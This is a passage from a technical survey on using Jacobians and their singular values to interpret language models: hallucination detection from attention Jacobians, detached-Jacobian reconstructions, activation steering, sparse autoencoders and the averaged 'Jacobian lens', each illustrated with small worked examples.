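J = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

For any vector u, the number uᵀJu is the variance of the entries of u, weighted by p. A variance cannot be negative, so J has no negative eigenvalues, and because J is also symmetric, its trace equals the sum of its singular values. The trace has a simple formula:

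trace of J = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …).

The trace is zero if all the attention weight is on one token and approaches 1 as the weight spreads over many. Ostmeier and colleagues reason that a large trace indicates an attention pattern that further training would easily change. They hypothesise that such a pattern has less support in the training data, so an answer that relies on it is more likely to be wrong.

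Whether spread-out attention counts as sensitive depends on how one measures the size of J:

| Attention weights | Trace | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal on 2 tokens | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equal on 100 tokens | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

When attention is spread equally over 100 tokens, J has 99 singular values of 0.01. Their sum is large, but no single direction of change in the scores has much effect. By either norm, attention split between two tokens is more sensitive than attention spread over 100. The hypothesis thus depends on using the trace as the measure. Ostmeier and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a real training update also depends on the gradient that reaches the head, which they do not measure.

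One study tested whether learning lowers the trace. It ran five training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B on 1,000 trivia questions and tracked the probability of the correct answer. For the tenth of the questions on which this probability rose most between checkpoints, the trace averaged about 0.0035 lower than for the middle 80 per cent. The difference was statistically clear but small for a quantity that ranges from 0 to 1.

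To predict correctness, Ostmeier and colleagues averaged the trace over tokens and heads and took a low average as a sign of a correct answer. They tested this score on five models and five question datasets covering general knowledge, medicine, mathematics and fact checking. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The trace's AUROC averaged 0.736, compared with 0.685 for another attention statistic, 0.655 for the certainty expressed in the model's output, and 0.646 for the entropy of the predicted tokens.

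The results varied widely between models:

| Model | Trace of J | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.815 | 0.580 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.821 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.800 | 0.576 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.733 | 0.706 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.536 | 0.723 |

Three of the five models belong to the Qwen3 family, where the trace works best. If each family counts equally, the trace averages about 0.69 and token entropy about 0.67, so most of the trace's lead disappears. On Llama-3.1-8B, the trace is barely better than guessing. Ostmeier and colleagues note that this is the only one of the five models that does not write out its reasoning before answering, but they do not settle on a cause.

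A classifier trained on the separate traces of all the heads reached about 0.87 on questions from the dataset it was trained on, but did no better than the plain average on other datasets.

The trace depends only on attention weights the model has already computed, so the score needs no backward pass and contains no information beyond how widely each head spreads its attention. The Jacobian gives a reason to expect spread-out attention to accompany mistakes, but the AUROC would be the same without that interpretation. The score also does not measure how much the answer depends on any word of the question, because J covers only the computation up to the attention weights.

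Other recent detectors use derivatives that cover more of the model. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) adds noise to the input embeddings and measures the norm of the resulting gradient, on the theory that confident mistakes are less stable than confident correct answers. This could help catch errors that a plain loss gradient misses because the model is confident. *HalluGuard* (2026) uses a score that includes the largest spectral norm of the model's Jacobian across the steps of generating an answer. The score also includes two terms from a different matrix, so its accuracy does not show how much the Jacobian contributes.

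## Reading and steering models with singular vectors

A norm gives only a size, while the singular vectors of a Jacobian also give input directions aᵢ and output directions bᵢ. Researchers have translated such directions into words and added them to a model's activations to see whether its output changes. Changing the activations this way can show cause and effect within one network, which the comparisons across networks could not.

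### A matrix that reproduces the output

The Jacobian predicts changes in a language model's output, but multiplying it by the input does not give the output itself. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, constructs a related matrix that does. The method relies on the fact that each nonlinear step in many language models multiplies something linear by a factor that depends on the input:

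- RMSNorm multiplies a vector by one over its root mean square.
- A gated layer multiplies each value by a gate.
- An attention head multiplies the vectors from earlier positions by attention weights and adds them up.

Golden runs the model normally and then treats all these factors as constants during backpropagation. Only matrix multiplications and additions remain. If the model also has no bias terms (constants added after a matrix multiplication), the final latent vector y is exactly a sum of one matrix product per token:

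y = J₁⁺x₁ + J₂⁺x₂ + … + J_T⁺x_T.

Golden calls these matrices the detached Jacobian, after the software command that excludes a quantity from differentiation. For Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the sum matched the model's output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic. An earlier version of the work, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), gives errors of about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic, so the error appears to come from rounding.

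The ordinary Jacobian came nowhere near the output in the same test. To see why, suppose that multiplying the input of a function f by c multiplies its output by cᵏ. Differentiating f(cx) = cᵏf(x) with respect to c, and then setting c = 1, gives

Jx = k f(x).

Jx therefore equals the output only when k = 1. If a gate and a value both grow in proportion to the input, their product has k = 2, so Jx is twice the output. Dividing a vector by its length has k = 0, so Jx is zero. A language model combines many such steps, so Jx need not match its output.

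### What the detached Jacobian leaves out

Take f(x) = x·g(x), where g is a gate. The product rule gives the true derivative as

g(x) + x·g′(x).

The detached derivative is g(x) alone. It omits the second term, which describes how the input changes the gate. For the activation function Swish, g is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

| x | Output | Detached derivative | True derivative | Detached derivative × x | True derivative × x |
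|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.762 | 0.881 | 1.091 | 1.762 | 2.182 |
| −1 | −0.269 | 0.269 | 0.072 | −0.269 | −0.072 |
| −2 | −0.238 | 0.119 | −0.091 | −0.238 | 0.182 |

The detached derivative always reproduces the output, but it can get the sign of a change wrong. Moving x from −2 to −1.9 lowers the output by 0.0088. The true derivative predicts a fall of 0.0091, while the detached one predicts a rise of 0.0119.

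In attention, the omitted term can be a token's whole effect. Suppose a head gives weight p to a token with value 10 and weight 1 − p to a token with value 0, so its output is 10p. A third token determines a score s, which sets p = sigmoid(s). At s = 0, the true derivative of the output with respect to s is 2.5, but the derivative is zero if the weights are held fixed. In "Ann has a cat and Ben has a dog. Ben's pet is a", the second "Ben" might work this way, by directing attention to "dog". The detached Jacobian would then leave out that part of its influence.

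*Transforming Rank* changed backpropagation through RMSNorm by holding the normalization factor fixed. This drops the projection, so the detached matrix has no singular value of zero.

The detached Jacobian thus divides the existing output into contributions from the tokens rather than measuring first-order influence. In the earlier example of a gate of 0.01 and a value of 100, it attributes the whole product to the value by convention.

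An exact reconstruction is a weak test of such a matrix, because many matrices map one given vector to another. Suppose the input is (3, 4) and the output is (5, 0). The matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0) reproduces that output exactly, even if the function returns (5, 0) for every input and so has a Jacobian of zero. Golden's matrices are far less arbitrary, because they come from the model's own weights. The small error confirms that the algebra and code are right, but whether the matrices help us understand the model depends on what else we can do with them.

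They are also exact at only one input. Golden expects the detached Jacobian to be extremely different even a short distance away, and the later version of the work calls the mapping "pointwise" linear instead of locally linear.

### Decoding the directions into words

Golden reads an output direction bᵢ by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix and listing the tokens with the highest scores. For an input direction aᵢ, Golden lists the tokens whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to aᵢ.

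The main example is the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". Llama 3.2 3B continued it with "most", and the leading output directions decoded to possible next words, including "most" and "first". The input directions decoded to variants of words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to other words with no clear connection to it. The longest rows of the matrix decoded to similar input words. Each row is the detached gradient of one output coordinate, so in this example the singular vectors added little information about the input beyond what single gradients provided.

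Golden also applied the method to the output of each layer. In Qwen 3 14B, which continued the sentence with "only", the directions from early layers were unintelligible. Words about bridges and roads were clear by layer 25, and "only" became prominent in later layers. Other directions decoded to "Saddam", "Mosul" and "Kuwait", which are less clearly related to a bridge in California.

Golden compared the output directions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 on 100 short phrases. For 21 phrases, the leading directions of both models gave common, plausible next words, such as "the" and "a" after "To see". For 38 phrases, Qwen's secondary directions included related words in other languages, mostly Chinese.

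We should expect some of the agreement with the predicted word. The contribution of one token to y is

J⁺x = σ₁(a₁·x)b₁ + σ₂(a₂·x)b₂ + …

If the first term is much larger than the rest, the contribution points almost exactly along b₁ or its opposite. The contributions sum to y, which by definition decodes to the model's prediction, so a token that supplies most of y must have a b₁ that decodes to something similar. The secondary directions are more informative, and a useful baseline would be to decode y and check which of their words don't appear there.

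Flipping the signs of both a₁ and b₁ leaves the matrix unchanged but swaps the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens for b₁. If the signs are chosen so that a₁·x is positive, b₁ points in the direction in which the token pushed y.

### How low is the rank?

Golden concludes that language models operate in "extremely low-dimensional subspaces". The measure behind this is the stable rank,

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/σ₁²,

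which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. Over the 100 phrases, the first token's matrix had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. At 1.01, the squares of all the other singular values add up to only 1 per cent of the square of the largest.

Stable rank gives little weight to a long tail of small values. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 of 0.1 has a stable rank of 1.01, but its effective rank by Chung and Kim's formula is 3.9. If the 99 values are 1 instead of 0.1, the stable rank is 1.99 and the effective rank is 59.7. The two measures can differ greatly for the same spectrum, so Golden's figures are not comparable with the effective ranks of image encoders.

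A low stable rank also doesn't guarantee that a few singular vectors reproduce the output. The size of term i depends on aᵢ·x as well as σᵢ, so a direction with a small singular value can still contribute substantially if the embedding lies mostly along aᵢ. One can check whether the first few terms are enough by rebuilding y from them and measuring the error.

The stable rank of the matrix from the embeddings to a given layer fell steadily with depth, while the stable rank of individual layers peaked near the end of the model. Multiplying matrices can itself lower the stable rank. A layer with the matrix diag(2, 1) has a stable rank of 1.25. Ten such layers in a row give diag(1024, 1), which has a stable rank of about 1.000001, even though no layer discards any information. The decline therefore doesn't necessarily mean that later layers narrow the computation down to one idea.

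In Golden's spectra, the first token had the largest singular values, even when it was a fixed marker for the start of the text. Ranking tokens by matrix size would therefore put this uninformative marker first, as ranking them by the length of their latent vectors does.

### Steering with a matrix

Steering changes a model's output by altering its activations while it runs. Golden computed the detached Jacobian at an intermediate layer for "The Golden Gate", a phrase that the models continue with "Bridge", then multiplied the embeddings of a new prompt by this matrix and mixed the result with the new prompt's own activations.

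Given "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B normally described a scene with two people, but when steered it wrote about the Golden Gate Bridge. When steered, Llama 3.1 8B continued a sentence about visiting Arizona by placing a "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" trail in the Grand Canyon. Golden gives one such example for each of three models and describes the results as a pilot.

Golden takes the success of steering as validation that the matrix captures the model's semantic representations. The examples show that something in the matrix can evoke the bridge. But a matrix with a stable rank near 1 maps almost every input to a multiple of b₁, so steering with the whole matrix may be nearly the same as adding one fixed vector. Adding b₁ alone at the same strength and comparing the results would test whether the rest of the matrix matters.

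### Steering with the top input directions

Ayyub and Strand (2026), in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, use the true Jacobian from the activations at a source layer to those at a later target layer. Their method, Power Steering, adds the Jacobian's top input directions to the source activations. To first order, these are the directions that change the target activations most. The method is named after power iteration, which finds these directions without forming the matrix.

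They compared it with two other ways of choosing a vector:

| Method | How it chooses the vector | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) | average difference in activations between examples with and without a behaviour | none |
| MELBO | nonlinear search for a vector of fixed length that causes a large change at the target layer | used in the search |
| Power Steering | top input directions of the Jacobian | at the original activations |

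CAA usually uses multiple-choice questions. The model processes each question twice, once followed by the answer that matches the behaviour and once by the answer that does not (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026).

Ayyub and Strand tested the methods on Qwen3-14B with seven of Anthropic's evaluations of advanced-AI risks. They measured steering by the difference between the logits of the possible answers at the first token, and by having a language model judge longer sampled responses. Power Steering and MELBO both steered more strongly than CAA on the target evaluation, and their effects carried over better to other evaluations. Power Steering was close to MELBO on the logit measure but modestly worse on sampled responses.

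CAA could do worse than steering with a singular vector if activations differ mostly along a direction that has little effect on later layers. For example, suppose the activations for the two answers differ by (10, 1), and the Jacobian to the target layer is diag(0, 5). The difference is largest along the first coordinate, which has no effect on the target. Scaled to length 1, the difference moves the target by only about 0.5, while the singular vector a₁ = (0, 1) moves it by 5.

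Power Steering has the opposite weakness, because a large change at the target layer may not change the answer. Suppose the Jacobian is diag(5, 1) and the difference between two answer logits is 10 times the second target coordinate. A unit step along a₁ moves the target by 5 without changing the logit difference, while a unit step along a₂ moves the target by 1 and the logit difference by 10. One can instead use the Jacobian from a layer to the logits, as in *an exploration of the j lens*, but the top singular direction may then include a shift common to all logits.

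The singular values also don't show which of the top directions affects a given behaviour, or with which sign, so someone still has to find that out. CAA gives one vector whose meaning is known in advance. A fair comparison should use one set of questions to choose among the Jacobian's directions and a different set for the final score, since the best of several candidates will look good partly by chance.

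MELBO can account for nonlinear changes in the network's response as a steering vector gets longer, while Power Steering uses only the slope of the response at zero length. Their similar logit results suggest that the slope contains most of the useful information for the first token of an answer. The gap on longer responses may arise because each new token changes the activations, making the directions computed from the original prompt less accurate.

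### What an intervention establishes

The correlation between effective rank and attribute binding could partly reflect differences between architectures. Steering avoids this problem because the weights and prompt stay the same and only the added vector changes, so any change in the answer is caused by the vector.

This does not show whether the model uses that direction when nothing is added to its activations. Adding a vector can create activations that no text would produce, and the model's response to them may have little to do with its normal computation. Steering at layer 7 also does not show which words of the prompt influence layer 7. One can test whether a word affects the answer through a₁ by changing the word, measuring how far the activations move along a₁, and checking whether cancelling that movement restores the original answer.

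Changing the output is also a fairly easy test for a singular vector, since a large enough random vector will usually change it too. A stricter test would compare a₁ with random vectors of the same length and with directions that have smaller singular values. The Jacobian predicts how much each should move the target, so one could check all of these predictions instead of only whether a₁ changes the output.

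### How far the linear prediction holds

The error of a first-order prediction typically grows with the square of the step, so doubling a small step makes the error about four times larger. Normalisation shows what happens when the step is no longer small. Suppose the residual stream is a vector h of length 100, and we add a perpendicular vector of length α. The next layer divides the sum by its length:

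| α | Predicted movement along the added vector | Actual movement | Remaining part along h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.0995 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 1,000 | 10.00 | 0.995 | 0.0995 |

The linear prediction is accurate for a step of a tenth of h's length, about 40 per cent too high for a step as long as h, and ten times too high for the longest step. It also keeps the part along h at 1, but at α = 1,000 the original vector has almost vanished from the next layer's input, so we would expect the text to get worse. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) limits the strength of its vectors to balance steering against text quality. Since vector lengths differ greatly between layers, a steering strength means little unless we compare it with the length of the activations.

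*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) examined how well one Jacobian applies to other prompts. It compared the Jacobians of individual layers across prompts in Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. The distribution of singular values was highly consistent across prompts, and the leading singular directions had nontrivial overlap. If the singular values are nearly the same for every prompt, so is any norm computed from them, and the Jacobians must differ mainly in their singular directions.

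This can be consistent with Golden's finding that the detached Jacobian changes completely over short distances. Golden's matrix covers the whole model and holds its gates fixed, whereas these are true Jacobians of single layers. Small differences between layers can accumulate when we multiply many of their Jacobians together.

If a single step is too long for the linear prediction to be accurate, one can take several shorter steps and recompute the Jacobian after each. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) does this for diffusion models, which create images by removing noise in stages. On small images of faces, the method computes the full Jacobian and its exact singular value decomposition at every active steering step. On Stable Diffusion, a larger model, it estimates only the leading input direction and starts each estimate from the previous one.

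Recomputing the Jacobian J does not always help. *FishBack* (2026) steers language models in 30 steps with a matrix of the form JᵀHJ, the same construction as the Fisher matrix pulled back to the embeddings. It computes J once, from randomised estimates that retain 50 directions, and updates only H. Recomputing J at every step took about 30 times as much computation and was less accurate, because the noise in each new estimate introduced more error than the outdated Jacobian did. An exact decomposition has no such noise, so the two approaches do not contradict each other. In practice, the error of a linear prediction depends on how accurately the Jacobian is estimated as well as on how far one moves.

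### Sparse autoencoders and influential latents

Singular vectors are always perpendicular to one another, but the concepts a model represents may not be. Sparse autoencoders offer another set of directions. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to write a model's latent vector y as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

y ≈ c + s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + …

Here the uᵢ are the learned directions, c is a constant vector, and most of the numbers sᵢ are zero for any given text. Each sᵢ is the activation of one latent of the autoencoder. Researchers usually interpret a latent by looking at texts that activate it strongly. A latent that is active whenever the text mentions bridges, for example, may stand for bridges.

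Strong activation shows that the latent describes y well, not that later layers use it. If z is an output score and q is its gradient with respect to y, the derivative of z with respect to sᵢ is q·uᵢ. To first order, setting the latent to zero lowers z by

sᵢ(q·uᵢ).

A latent with an activation of 10 and a derivative of 0.01 contributes 0.1, while one with an activation of 1 and a derivative of 2 contributes 2. Ranking them by activation would put the less influential one first.

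In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built on this distinction with GradSAE, which finds influential latents using the gradient of the model's output as well as the activations. They proposed that active latents contribute unequally to the output and that only the influential ones are effective for steering, and they report that their experiments support both ideas. This is the clearest parallel in language models to the difference between representation size and gradient size, because activation and gradient are both measured for the same latent on the same text.

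Multiplying activation by gradient gives zero for an inactive latent, even if switching it on would change the output greatly. The gradient alone is therefore more relevant for choosing a latent to add. Saturation can also hide the influence of two active latents that carry the same information.

### Sparse Jacobians between latents

A gradient with respect to latents shows which of them affect the output, but not how the model computed them. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training two sparse autoencoders together, one on the input and one on the output of an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token position separately. Entry (i, j) of the Jacobian between the two sets of latents gives the first-order effect of input latent j on output latent i.

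Ordinary sparse autoencoders keep few latents active, but every active output latent can still depend on every active input latent. Farnik and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the Jacobian's entries, which favours directions with few such connections. Only the entries between active latents matter, so with 32 active latents on each side there are at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 to consider, far fewer than in the full matrix between two large dictionaries.

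We cannot detect this kind of sparsity from singular values. The 2×2 identity matrix and a rotation of the plane by 45 degrees both have singular values of 1 and 1, but each output depends on one input under the identity and on both inputs under the rotation. The number of non-zero entries depends on which directions we use as coordinates, and the autoencoders learn directions that keep that number small.

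Farnik and colleagues found that the Jacobians became much sparser, while the autoencoders preserved the language model's performance about as well as ordinary ones. The effect was greater in trained language models than in the same models with randomised weights, so some of the sparsity reflects what the models have learned, not just the penalty.

Even when a Jacobian entry is small, a larger change to the input could have a strong effect, as happens with saturation. Farnik and colleagues checked for this and found that the MLPs were approximately linear when written in terms of the new latents, so the derivatives of the MLPs also describe larger changes. Their result does not cover attention, through which one token affects another, so a sparse Jacobian inside an MLP is not enough to trace a prediction back to a word in the prompt.

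## Averaging Jacobians over a corpus

A Jacobian describes a network at one input. To describe a network over many inputs, Hoffman et al. and Chung and Kim computed a number from each Jacobian and averaged the numbers. One can instead average the Jacobians entry by entry and study the resulting matrix. The two procedures can give very different answers because entries of opposite sign cancel in the averaged matrix.

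### One direction for every word

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used an averaged Jacobian to identify which words a model is ready to output. They call this method the Jacobian lens.

A small change to the residual stream at a middle layer and one token position changes the final layer's residual stream at that position and every later one. Each pair of source and target positions has its own d × d Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, sampled from a mix similar to a model's training data, to get one averaged Jacobian J̄ for each layer.

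They then multiplied J̄ by the unembedding matrix W. Each row of WJ̄ is the lens vector of one vocabulary token. If w is the row of W for "table", the lens vector of "table" is wᵀJ̄. Averaging and differentiation are both linear, so this is also the average of many gradients, each of which shows how the middle layer affects the dot product of w with the final residual stream. To first order, a step along the lens vector is the most effective way to raise that score on average, now or later in the text. (J̄ stops before the final normalisation, so the score is not quite a logit.)

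To read an activation h, one computes J̄h, normalises it, multiplies by W and lists the tokens with the highest scores. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to work out 3² − 2 silently. The top tokens included "arithmetic" at early layers, then "nine" and then "seven" at later ones. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise.

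Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians over many texts because the Jacobian of a single text mixes the model's general tendency to output a word with effects specific to that text. Suppose an activation stands for "hot". Strengthening it might raise the score of "cold" in a prompt for opposites, or of "chaud" in one for French translations. A tendency to raise the score of "hot" itself is more likely to be common to many texts, so it remains after averaging.

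They also tested a word that the model could say but had no immediate reason to. In a conversation about whether the model could detect a thought implanted in its activations, they added the lens vector of "lightning" to a user's message. The model named lightning when it reported the thought, but did not say the word earlier in its reply.

The older logit lens multiplies a middle layer's activation by W directly, which amounts to setting J̄ to the identity matrix. The tuned lens fits a linear map plus a constant to predict the model's output from each layer. On six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step, the Jacobian lens was the best of the three at listing that step, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets. The Jacobian lens was the worst at predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the tuned lens tends to skip the intermediate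 step and show the final answer.

### A small part of the vector with most of the effect

To test whether lens vectors affect what a model says, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They intervened on the activations to replace the model's choice. Let v₁ and v₂ be the lens vectors of "soccer" and "rugby", and let c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ be the part of the activation that lies in their plane. Exchanging c₁ and c₂ changes the activation by

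(c₁ − c₂)(v₂ − v₁).

If c₁ = 3 and c₂ = 0.5, the swap adds 2.5(v₂ − v₁). A shift common to all logits would add the same vector to v₁ and v₂, leaving v₂ − v₁ unchanged. After the swap, the model generated text saying it had thought of rugby.

The next experiment compared the size of a representation with its influence. To obtain a vector for a concept, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activation just before the model answered a request to talk about that concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then approximated the result by a sum of 16 lens vectors with no negative coefficients. This sum held a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the concept vector's variance (its squared length), so it was about a quarter as long as the whole vector. They repeated the swaps with each part separately, across fourteen categories:

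| What the swap used | Trials in which the new item reached the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors alone | 88% |
| The part of the concept vector made of 16 lens vectors | 59% |
| The rest of the concept vector | 5% |

New items came from outside the model's original top ten, so they could not succeed simply by having been likely answers already.

Gurnee and colleagues rescaled every change to the same length, because the rest of the concept vector is almost four times as long as the lens part and would otherwise have produced a much larger change. With equal lengths, the changes differ only in direction, and the success rate still falls from 59 to 5 per cent.

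The rest of the concept vector could also have worked indirectly, if later layers used it to rebuild the lens part. To check, Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values at every position and layer, and the 5 per cent fell to zero. In the implanted-thought experiment, the rest of the vector produced few reports even at several times the strength.

Lens vectors are defined using effects on output words, so they should be good at changing the word a model outputs, as Gurnee and colleagues note. Tests on reasoning are less circular. When a question required an unstated intermediate step, swapping that step's lens vector for another changed the final answer to match, and did so more often than swaps with logit-lens or tuned-lens directions. Removing the ten strongest lens directions across a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly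 zero, but hardly affected multiple-choice knowledge questions or sentiment classification.

Ranking the parts of a concept vector by length would therefore put the less influential part first. The same holds for activations in general. Lens vectors account for at most 10 per cent of their variance beyond what random directions would explain.

### What cancels in an average

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object that an averaged Jacobian may not behave like any of the matrices being averaged. Suppose an output has a derivative of +3 in half of all contexts and −3 in the other half. The average is 0, even though a small change to the input always moves the output three times as far. Squaring the derivatives before averaging gives 9, and the square root of that is 3, the correct typical size.

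For matrices, JᵀJ takes the place of the square. If a is an input direction of length 1, then

mean of ‖Ja‖² = aᵀ(mean of JᵀJ)a,

so the leading eigenvector of the averaged JᵀJ is the input direction with the greatest root-mean-square effect. To see what averaging J leaves out, write each Jacobian as J̄ + D, where D is its deviation from the average. The deviations average to zero, so the cross terms vanish and

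mean of ‖Ja‖² = ‖J̄a‖² + mean of ‖Da‖².

J̄ determines only the first term on the right. The second can be large, as in this example with two equally common contexts:

| Matrix | Stretch of the first input coordinate | Stretch of the second |
|---|---|---|
| First context, diag(2, 3) | 2 | 3 |
| Second context, diag(2, −3) | 2 | 3 |
| Averaged Jacobian, diag(2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Square root of the averaged JᵀJ, diag(2, 3) | 2 | 3 |

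The second input coordinate has the greater effect in both contexts but none in the averaged Jacobian.

Averaging JᵀJ keeps the size of an effect but discards its direction in the output, so we could not multiply the result by W to find out which words an activation promotes. The average of J is the natural choice for finding those words, but the average of JᵀJ is safer for measuring how much an input matters.

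By the triangle inequality, the spectral and Frobenius norms of J̄ are at most the average norms of the individual Jacobians, and cancellation can make them smaller. Averaging can increase or decrease effective rank. For example, diag(5, 0) and diag(0, 5) each have effective rank 1, but their average, diag(2.5, 2.5), has effective rank 2. Ostrow and colleagues give a larger example in which every matrix has the same steeply falling spectrum, but the spectrum of the average is flat.

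They also computed exact Jacobians for four language models with about 2 to 14 billion parameters. The 96 texts included encyclopedia articles in six languages, code, news, poems, contracts and recipes. For each model, they took 768 Jacobians from the middle layer to the last layer one token ahead, and plotted the 100 largest singular values of each in a two-dimensional projection. The averaged Jacobian did not resemble the individual ones, and the same was true of the singular directions. The plots show that the spectra differ, but not how much influence the average misses. Comparing ‖J̄a‖² with the mean of ‖Ja‖² for the leading directions would measure that.

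### Magnitude and two kinds of coherence

The effect of a direction can cancel between positions in one text or between texts. Ostrow and colleagues separate these losses with an exact formula. Fix an input direction a of length 1, and let K be the Jacobian from one position to a later one in some context. Define three lengths:

- M is the average of ‖Ka‖ over all contexts and later positions.
- L is the result of averaging the vectors Ka over positions within each context, taking the length of each average, and averaging those lengths over contexts.
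- N is the length of the average of Ka over everything, which is ‖J̄a‖.

Multiplying and dividing by M and L gives

‖J̄a‖ = M × (L/M) × (N/L).

M is the magnitude of the effect, L/M is its coherence over positions, and N/L is its coherence over contexts. Both ratios lie between 0 and 1, because an average of vectors is never longer than the average of their lengths. The product of these three factors is N, and the largest singular value of J̄ is the maximum of N over all a. Each later singular value is the maximum over directions perpendicular to those that gave the earlier singular values.

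Suppose the output is one number and a has these effects on it:

| | Next position | Position after that | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First context | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Second context | 1 | −3 | −1 |

The average size of the four effects is M = 2.5. Averaging over positions first gives two averages of sizes 3 and 1, so L = 2, and the overall average has size N = 1. Coherence is therefore L/M = 0.8 over positions and N/L = 0.5 over contexts, and 2.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. If we averaged over contexts first, the coherences would be 0.67 over positions and 0.6 over contexts. Their product is the same, but the split of the loss between positions and contexts depends partly on the order we choose.

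If an effect is +3 in one context and −3 in another, its magnitude is 3 and its coherence over contexts is 0. A document's topic might have high coherence over positions, because it makes related words more likely throughout, while information about the next part of speech might have low coherence. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that this bias towards steady effects explains why the lens finds a concept that a model has been told to keep in mind while copying unrelated text.

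Changing the weights used in the average can also reveal effects that vary quickly. If an effect alternates between +1 and −1 from one position to the next, its ordinary average over an even number of positions is 0. Multiplying every other term by −1 before averaging gives an average of size 1. Ostrow and colleagues generalise this to any frequency, which gives a family of lenses for slow and fast effects.

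### Tests with known hidden variables

To check the factorisation in trained networks, Ostrow and colleagues created artificial sequences with three hidden variables. Each variable moves around a ring of two or eight states and sometimes jumps to a random state. Each token reveals either the states of all three variables or nothing, so a good predictor has to remember them. The best possible predictor is known exactly, and small two-layer transformers learned to match it.

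The first test varied the probability that a variable continued on its course instead of jumping, using 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. A more persistent variable remains useful for longer, which makes its effect larger but not more coherent. As predicted, the leading singular directions of the averaged Jacobian followed the order of persistence in every training run.

The second test varied how far a variable moved at each step around a ring of eight states. A variable that moves four places is on the opposite side of the ring at every step, so its effect alternates in sign. If the effect also halves at each step, the total over later positions is

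−1/2 + 1/4 − 1/8 + … = −1/3,

compared with 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 for a variable that stays put. The order was again as predicted in every run at the first layer, and in all but one at the second.

In the third test, each token also carried a key for every variable. The key determined whether a state revealed by the next token had its usual meaning or the opposite one. Reversing the meaning in half the cases should reduce coherence over contexts to zero. The singular directions had the predicted order, but the transformers' measured coherence was well above zero. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may be biased towards processing information the same way in every context.

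These tests support using the formula to predict which variables an averaged Jacobian will show first. Ostrow and colleagues acknowledge that the networks were tiny and the tasks easy. The same test cannot be run on a large language model, because nobody knows its hidden variables in advance.

Ostrow and colleagues also prove that the singular values of J̄ do not determine how much of the activations' variance its directions explain. Suppose the first coordinate always has an effect of 3, while the second has an effect of +3 or −3 equally often. The second effect averages to zero, so the averaged Jacobian is diag(3, 0). If the first coordinate has a variance of 0.07 and the second a variance of 1, the first explains 6.5 per cent of the total variance. Swapping the two variances raises this to 93.5 per cent without changing any Jacobian.

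This result is consistent with the 6 to 7 per cent of variance that Gurnee and colleagues found, but it would be consistent with any other share too. The proof shows that a direction can be influential even if it accounts for little of the variance. It doesn't explain why the share is small in Claude.

### The average derivative as a best linear fit

The lens multiplies a whole activation by J̄, although a derivative predicts only the effects of small changes. Golden found that multiplying a single input by its Jacobian gave a result far from the model's output. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, argue that averaging makes the multiplication reasonable, because the averaged Jacobian approximates the best linear prediction of the final layer from the middle one.

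Their argument uses Stein's lemma. Let h be a single number with probability density p, mean μ and variance s², and let f(h) be the output. For functions that do not grow too fast, integration by parts gives

mean of f′(h) = ∫ f′(h)p(h) dh = −∫ f(h)p′(h) dh.

If h has a normal distribution, then p′(h) = −(h − μ)p(h)/s², so

mean of f′(h) = (mean of f(h)(h − μ))/s².

The right-hand side is the covariance of f(h) and h divided by the variance of h, which is the slope of the least-squares line through the data. The same result holds for vectors, with J̄ as the matrix of slopes.

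The lemma requires h to be normally distributed. Let f(h) = h between −1 and 1, and let f stay at −1 or 1 outside that range. If h is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin are both 0.68. If h is instead ±0.5 in 99 per cent of cases and ±100 in the rest, the average derivative is 0.99, but the rare large values reduce the slope to 0.012.

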